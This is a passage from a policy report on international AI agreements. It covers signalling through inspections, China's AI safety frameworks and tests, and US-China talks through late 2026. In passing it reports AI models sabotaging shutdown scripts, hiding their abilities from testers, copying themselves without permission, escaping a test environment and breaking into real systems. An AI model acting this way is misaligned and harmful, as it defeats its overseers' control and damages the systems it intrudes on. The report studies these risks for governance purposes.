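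Averages like these don't guarantee that a democracy will comply in a particular case. Hathaway's data on torture contain no scores for the United States, because the State Department does not report on its own country. The United States ratified the torture convention in 1994. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that after 2001 the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons and subjected at least 39 of them to what the agency called enhanced interrogation, including waterboarding. The American press exposed the programme, a president ended it, and Congress later tightened the law, but nobody who designed or approved it has stood trial.

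Democracies also leave or reject agreements. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and its defensive research. It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2018 it abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, because they feared Russia.

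When a state gives notice that it is leaving an agreement, other states can prepare, whereas they may learn of secret cheating only from a defector. But Chinese negotiators have reason to doubt that an American promise would outlast the next election, and American negotiators have reason to doubt that a Chinese promise covers the army.

### What a signature is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a signature should change an observer's mind. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government would comply with an agreement on dangerous AI. Suppose also that a government that would comply signs 90 percent of the time, and that one that would not comply still signs 80 percent of the time, because signing is cheap and refusing looks bad. The chance that a signatory will comply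 is then:

(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 33 percent

The signature raises the estimated chance of compliance by only about three percentage points. Suppose the agreement includes intrusive inspections that 80 percent of compliers but only 20 percent of non-compliers would accept.

| What the government does | Chance that a complier does this | Chance that a non-complier does this | Observer's estimate afterwards |
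|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Refuses to sign | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Accepts inspections | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Refuses inspections | 20% | 80% | 10% |

With the same starting estimate of 30 percent, the result depends only on the ratio between the two chances. That ratio is 90 to 80, or about 1.1, for a signature and 80 to 20, or 4, for inspections. Economists and political scientists call an act a costly signal if an insincere government would find it much harder to perform than a sincere one. Simmons distinguishes the burdens a government takes on when it joins from the consequences it faces if it breaks its word. Inspections impose both, because a government must admit inspectors from the start and will probably be caught if it cheats.

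The illustrative ratios are plausible. Among the more democratic countries in Hathaway's figures, 49 percent of those with the least torture ratified the convention, as did 51 percent of those with the most, so an observer could learn almost nothing from ratification about whether a country tortured little or a lot. The rates for accepting Article 21 were 42 percent and 2 percent, a ratio of 21. This comparison uses only the two extremes, so it makes Article 21 look more informative than it would be for a typical country.

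The example treats inspections only as a signal, but they also change behaviour. A government that might have cheated may decide not to if it expects to be caught, which would push the true figure above 63 percent. Inspections can also give false reassurance. Iraq accepted international inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but built a secret weapons programme at undeclared sites, where inspectors did not go. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

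The shared wording of Chinese and OECD rules on AI is more like signing an agreement than accepting inspections, because almost any government can adopt the words without giving up much. The same is true of the non-binding AI declarations that both China and the United States have signed. An observer learns more from a government's refusal to sign one of these declarations than from its signature, because refusals are rarer.

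### Kept and broken agreements

| Case | Did the government want the result anyway? | Could others see a breach? | Cost of joining | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture convention without the optional articles | Repressive governments did not | Seldom | Low | Frequent breaches |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The Soviet leadership did not | No | Low | Secret programme for almost two decades |
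| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Both did, for about 25 years | Yes, by satellite | High: neither side could defend its whole territory | One large breach found and reversed; the United States left in 2002 |
| Ban on CFC-11 | Beijing did, but some factories did not | Yes, from the air | Moderate, with foreign money to help | Breach found and reversed |
| Nuclear locks | Both did | Not needed | None | Both sides developed locks |

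Self-interest explains most of the cases in the table. Governments largely kept agreements that required what they wanted to do anyway, and the United States left the missile treaty when it decided it wanted missile defences more. Treaties still seem to do more than record what governments had already decided, although some political scientists conclude from such cases that they don't. Beijing, for example, had paid little attention to illegal foam factories until foreign scientists published their measurements.

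Being able to observe a breach matters most when a state has mixed interests in complying. Hollyer and Rosendorff name three conditions for enforcing any international agreement: others must be able to observe a breach, the breach must carry a penalty, and someone must be willing to apply it. Human rights treaties are weak on all three. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* (2009) counts a state as a violator of the torture convention in any year with at least one reported incident, and as a systematic violator in any year with at least 50. By these definitions, 83 percent of the convention's members violated it in an average year, and 42 percent did so systematically.

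If a treaty demands little of its members, nearly every government joins, and membership is weak evidence of how any of them will behave. Stricter terms make membership more informative but may keep out the governments whose conduct matters most. An AI agreement without China or the United States would be close to useless, so negotiators cannot solve the problem just by making the terms stricter. They could instead follow the torture convention, which combines a text that everyone can sign with optional commitments that show which governments intend to comply.

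*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises the broadest evidence on which treaties work, Poirier and Hoffman's review of 224 studies. The review found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for those on trade and finance. Simmons's account of trade agreements offers a likely reason. A country that breaks a trade agreement can lose access to its partner's market the following month, so each side has a continuing reason to comply and a ready way to punish the other. Poirier and Hoffman recommend enforcement mechanisms for other kinds of treaty.

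An agreement on catastrophic AI risk could share some of these advantages, since each side would gain if the other stopped building something dangerous and could resume its own work if the other cheated. But a breach could be harder to detect than a missile radar built in the open or CFC-11 drifting across the Yellow Sea. A company or an army can train a dangerous model in a building that looks like any other data centre, and a government that suspected a breach might have no better evidence than Western scientists had about Sverdlovsk in 1979.

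## How far does China act on catastrophic AI risk?

Foreign governments cannot see inside Chinese data centres, but they can see what Chinese officials say about catastrophic risk, which bodies deal with it, what those bodies test, and what the law requires of companies. Some of these are stronger evidence than others. A government gives up almost nothing by making a speech, but it gives up some economic benefit by imposing a rule that delays a profitable model.

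| Kind of evidence | Furthest China had gone by late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Xi Jinping wants AI to stay under human control; a national framework describes models that resist shutdown | Strong evidence of concern, weak evidence of action |
| Institutions | A standards group for AI safety; a network of research bodies that speaks for China abroad | Moderate |
| Tests | Chinese researchers test models for weapons misuse, hacking, deception and self-replication | Moderate, because no regulator is known to act on the results |
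| Duties | Guidelines on AI agents; no known binding rule that requires tests for weapons misuse or loss of control | Weak |

### Words

Under the CAC's guidance, TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The Framework is advice to companies and officials. Its passages on loss of control have become more specific each year, as shown by comparing The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) with the newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

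| Version | Loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 (2025) | The same could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle of governance |
| 3.0 (2026) | Models have already disabled shutdown scripts, hidden their abilities from testers and broken into real systems; AI has begun to improve itself |

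Version 2.0 also warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It sorted risks into five grades, from low to "extremely serious", based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*).

Version 3.0 describes some loss of control as having already happened. It attributes its examples to industry reports and names no models. The shutdown case closely resembles a 2025 experiment by the American group Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script. Chinese models have caused similar problems. In August 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment that Britain's AI Security Institute had built to contain it.

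The new version also commits China to studying shared norms for "catastrophic risks", but the same paragraph makes promoting innovation the "first priority". Its list of safety risks includes foreign countries using export controls to cut off the supply of chips. That is a risk to *anquan* in the sense of national security, and safety engineers in London or San Francisco would not list it alongside a model that resists shutdown.

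Senior leaders have also addressed AI risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of China's top seven officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time and said that AI should "always remain under human control". In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a comprehensive risk control system set up quickly.

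Chen worries mostly about what other countries' models could do to China. That makes the worry more believable as a motive, since a security minister has obvious reasons to fear a hacking tool in a rival's hands. But it could just as easily lead China to build its own hacking model as to limit such models.

The officials and advisers who write the detailed plans have been calmer. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report on AI safety that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and how mature the technology is. It rated data leaks from customer-service chatbots a medium priority and loss of control over human-level AI "medium-low", because CAICT judged the harm from loss of control very severe but unlikely in the near term.

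Concordia AI, which describes the report in *AI Safety in China #24*, finds it more surprising that CAICT left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse altogether, since CAICT's president had publicly stressed those dangers. Three days later, in a white paper on arms control, the central government did call the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals an "increasingly prominent" risk. The white paper's sections on biological, nuclear and cyber threats did not mention AI.

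CAICT's ranking is a defensible guide to this year's spending, and CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. But its method raises a danger's priority only as the technology matures, so the preparation could start too late. The ranking is also a year old and predates some of the incidents that TC260 now cites, such as models breaking into real systems.

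### Institutions

Chinese officials present the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as their counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. It launched in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Its founding document calls for warning thresholds for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

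AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in October 2025, found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Its Chinese name means "network", which is more accurate because it links existing bodies such as Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. Canada and France also built their institutes as coalitions, so the structure alone doesn't show a lack of commitment. The Party called for a domestic "AI safety supervision system" in July 2024, but CnAISDA was not set up to test models or advise regulators and exists mostly for dialogue with foreigners.

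The United States made that harder in March 2025 by putting one of CnAISDA's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on the Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it. The listing does not forbid conversation, but its limits are unclear enough to discourage it.

TC260's new working group on AI safety is more promising, because TC260 writes standards that companies follow. Until March 2026, a general group for emerging technologies, including quantum computing, handled TC260's AI safety work. Zhou Bowen, who chairs the new group, directs Shanghai AI Lab, which has published China's most serious tests for catastrophic risk. At the group's first meeting, he asked members to anticipate risks from the most advanced models and to explore whether countries could recognise each other's test results. One vice-chair comes from the police ministry's Third Research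 Institute, which also helped to draft the 2025 standard.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the committee's six priorities for 2026: grading AI applications, assessing companies' security, companion chatbots, AI agents, guardrails, and data protection. Work on agents and guardrails could reduce the chance of losing control of AI, but none of the six is specifically about weapons misuse or catastrophe. *AI Safety in China* also notes that most of the 11 threats in the committee's 90-page report on agents are near-term problems, such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools, although the report also covers ways for people to step in and limit what an agent may do.

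### Tests

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks that looks much like those of Western developers. It sets a "yellow line" and a "red line" for each danger, such as cyberattacks, deception, self-replication or help with biological weapons. A developer may release a model below the yellow line and keep monitoring it. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled access. A model past the red line should not be released, and its developer may have to stop work on it.

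Shanghai AI Lab then tested leading Chinese and foreign models, partly with software from Britain's AI Security Institute. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people, and the testers could not rule out that most belonged there for biology and chemistry too. In another study, the lab put 21 models in situations where copying themselves would be useful, such as when they faced a cut to their computing resources. More than half showed a tendency to copy themselves without permission. These tests measure roughly the same things as American and British ones, and they are the best evidence from China that the three countries can mean the same thing when they use the same terms.

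Concordia runs a monitoring platform that tracks how such risks change over time. It gives each model a risk index, which combines how capable the model is in a dangerous field with how well its safeguards hold. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports how far the highest index among all models had risen in a year:

| Field | Rise in the highest index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
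| Biological | 38% |
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Chemical | 17% |

Scores for the GPT and Claude models were low and stable. Scores for the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell, which suggests that Chinese developers can improve their safeguards when they try.

In May 2026 Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform at the Shanghai conference in July. By August, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. New tests may account for part of the increase, which makes the 2025 and 2026 figures hard to compare, but both point in the same direction. Concordia is a private organisation and no one is obliged to act on its findings, so a Chinese company whose model scores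 badly can go on selling it.

State bodies have tested less. Along with its November 2025 report, CAICT published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of the more sophisticated attempts to trick them. There is good reason to take the tests seriously, because a state-affiliated body published these unflattering figures about Chinese companies' products.

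CAICT went further in February 2026, when it added frontier safety to its AI Safety Benchmark. The new part covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year included only part of the benchmark, and the first results covered agents on phones and other devices. Concordia could not tell when CAICT would run the remaining tests and publish the results.

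Another institute under the same ministry began recruiting companies in July 2026 to build a separate benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 risks in five categories. The 2025 standard, which the institute helped to draft, also has 31 risks in five categories. So the ministry already had an ambitious frontier benchmark on paper, but was putting new effort into what looks like another version of the chatbot content tests.

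### Duties

A February 2024 technical document on chatbot safety from China's TC260 mentioned weapons in one clause. Companies used the document when they filed their models with the CAC.

| Date | Document | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | TC260 technical document | Providers "shall" be cautious about AI that can deceive humans, replicate or modify itself, and focus on its use to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons |
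| May 2024 | Draft national standard | Clause gone; the overview names cybersecurity, data security and personal information instead |
| April 2025 | Final national standard (the 2025 standard) | No general chapter where such a clause would fit; no weapons among the 31 risks |

The clause was weaker than it looks because it was in the chapter of general provisions, while the tests that providers had to run and report were in a later chapter and covered only the 31 risks. A company could pass every test without asking its model about nerve agents. Deleting the clause therefore changed little in practice, but the drafters could easily have turned it into a test instead. The clause's warning would also have carried more weight in the national standard, which had more legal standing than the document it replaced.

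Nobody has published the reason for the omission. The May draft from the State Administration for Market Regulation concentrates on the key problems that generative AI services face now, and its drafters may have thought that weapons belonged in another document. Four months later, the same committee included weapons and loss of control in the first AI Safety Governance Framework. Even on this charitable account, the concern moved from a document that companies used in filings to a non-binding one. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* notes that the final standards cover current harms but leave out emerging frontier risks.

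Several later texts could have filled the gap:

- **Cybersecurity Law.** In October 2025 lawmakers added an article on AI, which promises state support for research and better monitoring of risk. It gives developers no new duties, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out.
- **Emergency response.** TC260's guidelines of September 2025 sort AI incidents into four levels. An example of the most serious is large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. They touch briefly on cyberattacks but do not cover weapons or loss of control.
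- **AI agents.** In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that ask developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. They name "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave final decisions to the user. This is the closest China has come to a duty on frontier risk, but an agent that deletes a company's files is a more likely target than one that escapes.
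- **Export controls.** In October 2026 Concordia reported new Chinese export controls on AI, which it did not expect to end the release of open-weight models, the kind that anyone can download.

China seems to have no binding rule that makes a developer test for catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The same is true of the United States at the federal level, although California and the EU have such rules.

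A non-binding document can still have force in China. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that the Framework is not compulsory but that regulators can measure companies against it (reproduced in 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). CAC officials already test models before release and can hold them back. In principle, they could refuse a model that helped with pathogens without any new law, though there is no public case in which they have done so.

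China's legislators could settle the matter with a general AI law. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who leads one of two groups of scholars drafting model laws, has proposed letting the central government suspend the development or use of AI that threatens human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. In 2026 both groups included extreme risks in their proposals. That August, a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into AI legislation. But the government first announced plans for such a law in 2023, and its later plans have been vaguer.

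### Promises by companies

Three Chinese companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was among the 16 AI companies that signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI were among the four that joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to set out which risks the company would find intolerable, how it would tell when a model was getting close to them, and what it would do then. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below its own limit.

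According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies worldwide had published frameworks by November, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. Those companies included most of the American signatories.

The American companies did better on the easier parts of the promise than on the harder ones. xAI published only a draft of its safety framework in time for the Paris summit, missed its own deadline for the final version and finished it in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its safety documentation. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the option to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar ones, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop.

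The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), an expert assessment by an American campaign group, found that Meta had set its trigger for action too high and that xAI did not explain what would happen once a model crossed its thresholds. It gave no company more than a C+, and Meta and xAI scored about as badly as the three Chinese companies it graded. Z.ai, one of the three, had joined four American developers in describing how it assesses risk, but the index's reviewers thought the disclosures still neglected important dangers and the outside reviews were far from independent.

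Chinese companies have also made promises at home. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments through an industry alliance connected with CAICT. The text closely follows the Seoul commitments. A slightly stronger version appeared at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not sign it. Thirteen companies signed a separate set on AI agents in February 2026. Nobody seems to have published a check of how many of these commitments the companies have kept.

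There were signs of change in the autumn of 2026. Concordia reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance had set up a safety department, and Moonshot had limited what its Kimi models would do to help with cyberattacks. These measures came when American companies were disclosing escapes and break-ins by their models, and when Chinese customers and officials had new reasons to ask questions. Companies that act for commercial reasons may well stop for commercial reasons too, but these measures are more useful to a buyer or regulator than another signed commitment.

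### Real concern or paper?

Those who think the concern is real can point to how fast it has spread. By Concordia's count, Chinese researchers published 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025 (EconoTimes, *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear*, 2026). Warnings that came mainly from scientists in 2023 now appear in Xi's speeches. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) think the Framework may preview technical standards and perhaps regulations, and Chinese content rules did develop that way. The leadership also has its own reasons to fear an AI system that nobody could shut down.

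The best argument on the other side is that China has moved more slowly on catastrophic risk than on chatbots. TC260 took 18 months to turn its first draft on chatbot content, published in October 2023, into a national standard. The first Framework warned about loss of control more than two years ago, and no standard on catastrophic risk has followed. The CAC can move even faster, as it did when it published draft rules on companion chatbots in December 2025 and made them binding by the following July. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes the shortage of binding rules to a more cautious government that prefers to work through TC260, but the companion rules suggest that the caution is selective.

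Chinese policymakers may judge the danger differently. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), they mostly see AI as powerful but governable. If they are right, guidelines and monitoring are a sensible response, and American warnings are exaggerated. A gap between words and rules would then reflect an honest difference of opinion, not necessarily bad faith.

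Open-weight models are the hardest part of China's record to explain in this way. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download. TC260 warns in the 2026 Framework that users can remove such a model's safeguards and that developers cannot fix every copy after release. Legal scholars and company researchers, including the main drafters of both model AI laws, wrote in *Science* in 2025 that Chinese regulation exempts open-source release, and suggested more caution with frontier models. They have not yet persuaded the government, which sees open models as a source of influence and a defence against American export controls. A rule that made companies test a model for weapons misuse before releasing its weights would reduce that advantage, so adopting one would be much better evidence of concern than another edition of the Framework.

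## What have US-China talks on AI risk produced?

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. According to American officials, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these commitments requires either government to test or restrict AI models or to admit inspectors. The two governments' accounts of what they agreed also differ.

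### Declarations since 2023

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, at a summit in England. The declaration defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time. It warns that they could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentions cyberattacks, biotechnology and problems of control. The signatories resolved only to support research and to meet again. The summit's most lasting product is probably the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular scientific review whose first advisory panel had members from both countries.

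Later texts divided the two governments, though not in a consistent way.

| Text | Main subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Thresholds for severe risk from frontier AI | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Military AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
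| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined | Signed |
| Military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Military AI | Declined | Declined |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Wide access to trustworthy AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |

All six are voluntary. The Seoul ministerial statement deals most directly with catastrophic risk, but China did not join it. The United States refused to sign the Paris text, which said little about catastrophic risk, and Vice President JD Vance used the summit mainly to warn against excessive regulation.

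It is hard to infer much from the refusals. The September 2024 military blueprint included a passage on keeping human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse the blueprint, but two months later Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed on much the same principle. China may have objected to the forum or to another part of the text.

### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to begin government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. A likely reason, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, is that the White House National Security Council and the State Department, which ran the American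 side, treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Chinese technology ministries had only supporting roles.

The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American technology restrictions. They never held a second round.

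In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. But the statement is not a treaty, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping to it. It also required little of them, since neither had announced any plan to let a computer launch missiles. The statement doesn't cover AI that analyses radar data or advises commanders, so a president could comply with it and still decide to use nuclear weapons because of an AI system's false alarm.

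### Beijing, May 2026

The Trump administration at first let the talks lapse. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a participant in the presidential transition who had urged the new team to continue them but found little interest. That changed in spring 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May, a senior American official said the White House wanted a channel to communicate with China about AI.

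The Beijing summit between Trump and Xi produced only one commitment on AI, which was to hold talks between the two governments. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced the agreement on 19 May but gave no date or agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chow (2026) found in July that the governments had still announced few details, in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

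### Washington, September 2026

In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. Instead, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI as part of their eighth round of trade talks, in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence at the end. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, which leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva.

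Trade officials meet often, so they may give AI more regular attention than the diplomats did in 2024. But they also negotiate by trading concessions. Xi's main requests that week included looser American controls on chips, and a safety measure could easily be traded for that.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi said that AI must always be "under human control" (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

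At the end of the visit, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the same two measures. China's foreign ministry added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

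| Matter | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which both leaders agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Agenda of the dialogue | Risks and benefits; Bessent also expected checks before release and human authority over important decisions | Risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November |
| Shenzhen summit: general AI safety | Agreement that some guardrails are needed | The two countries should keep AI always under human control |
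| Shenzhen summit: military AI | Humans must be involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | No such agreement in the written statements |

The dispute over the name could affect which incidents the channel covers. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump prefers "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans at almost everything. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" might not cover a runaway coding agent, while under the Chinese reading it could cover any chatbot failure.

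According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the consultant Paul Triolo expected in July that the negotiators would agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. They have published no such definition, and do not seem to share even a name for the subject of their talks.

### The incident channel

Bessent has said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. The original American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security. Almost everything else about the channel is unknown:

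- **Staff.** EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would run it on either side.
- **Trigger.** The fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained what a notification would contain.
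- **Response.** Neither government has said what the country that receives a warning should do, or whether the sender owes it any further information.
- **Start date.** In November Bessent still spoke of the channel as something the countries were setting up.

A short 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how much more a text of this kind can contain, including a trigger, a deadline and a duty to act. Each country had to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to do everything it could to make it harmless.

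The channel is meant to reduce a real danger. Suppose an American model breaks out of a test and gets into the network of a Chinese port. Chinese defenders would see a skilled intrusion from American servers and have good reason to suspect the American military. Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. A quick call from Washington could prevent that mistake if Beijing believed it. But a government whose hackers had been caught could also claim that a model had escaped, so a warning would need evidence, such as the test logs.

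A government also can't call to warn another about an incident that its companies have not noticed or reported. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

China has also sometimes declined to use existing communication channels. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

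### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some guardrails, but he did not say what they were. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes him as saying "joint guardrails", while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) has "minimum guardrails". According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump rejected global rules that might constrain AI at the summit, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

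Trump's two positions are compatible, because an arrangement between two governments is not a global regime. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made the same distinction in September, when he welcomed dialogue on superintelligence as long as it did not "drift toward global governance".

Bessent made the most specific claim a day later. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the presidents agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he describes a narrower promise, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both versions go further than the Lima promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Lima promise appeared in both governments' accounts, while Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree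 on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the new one in the written statements released after the talks. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

It is unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. Yonhap took the phrase "next exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, but the Chinese statement described a separate AI dialogue. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a date for that dialogue. On 24 November, five days after the summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the session in the Chinese outlet Caixin as set for that month. Neither government seems to have published an agenda, a list of participants or a result.

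### "Guardrails" and "human control"

Both governments now use these words, and no text from the talks defines them. "Human control" has had at least three meanings:

| Who used it | What humans are supposed to control |
|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Bessent, on Shenzhen, 2026 | Military decisions, or perhaps only major operations |
| Xi, in Washington and Shenzhen, 2026 | AI in general |

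Only the Lima version names a particular decision, so it is the only one a government could clearly break. Bessent's version could, for example, allow a commander to approve a drone mission in the morning and let the drones choose their own targets until nightfall, because a human was involved in launching the operation. Many people who campaign for human control of weapons would say this is exactly what they want to prevent.

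Xi's phrase is broader still. Roytburg notes that it closely resembled what speakers had told the UN Security Council a day earlier, when the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". The word "demonstrably", which Xi's phrase lacks, implies that someone must be able to prove that AI remains under control.

The term "guardrails" has been used even more loosely. In September Trump wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice, which can prosecute American companies but has no authority over Chinese laboratories. By November he was using the word for something the two countries would share.

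### Separate groupings

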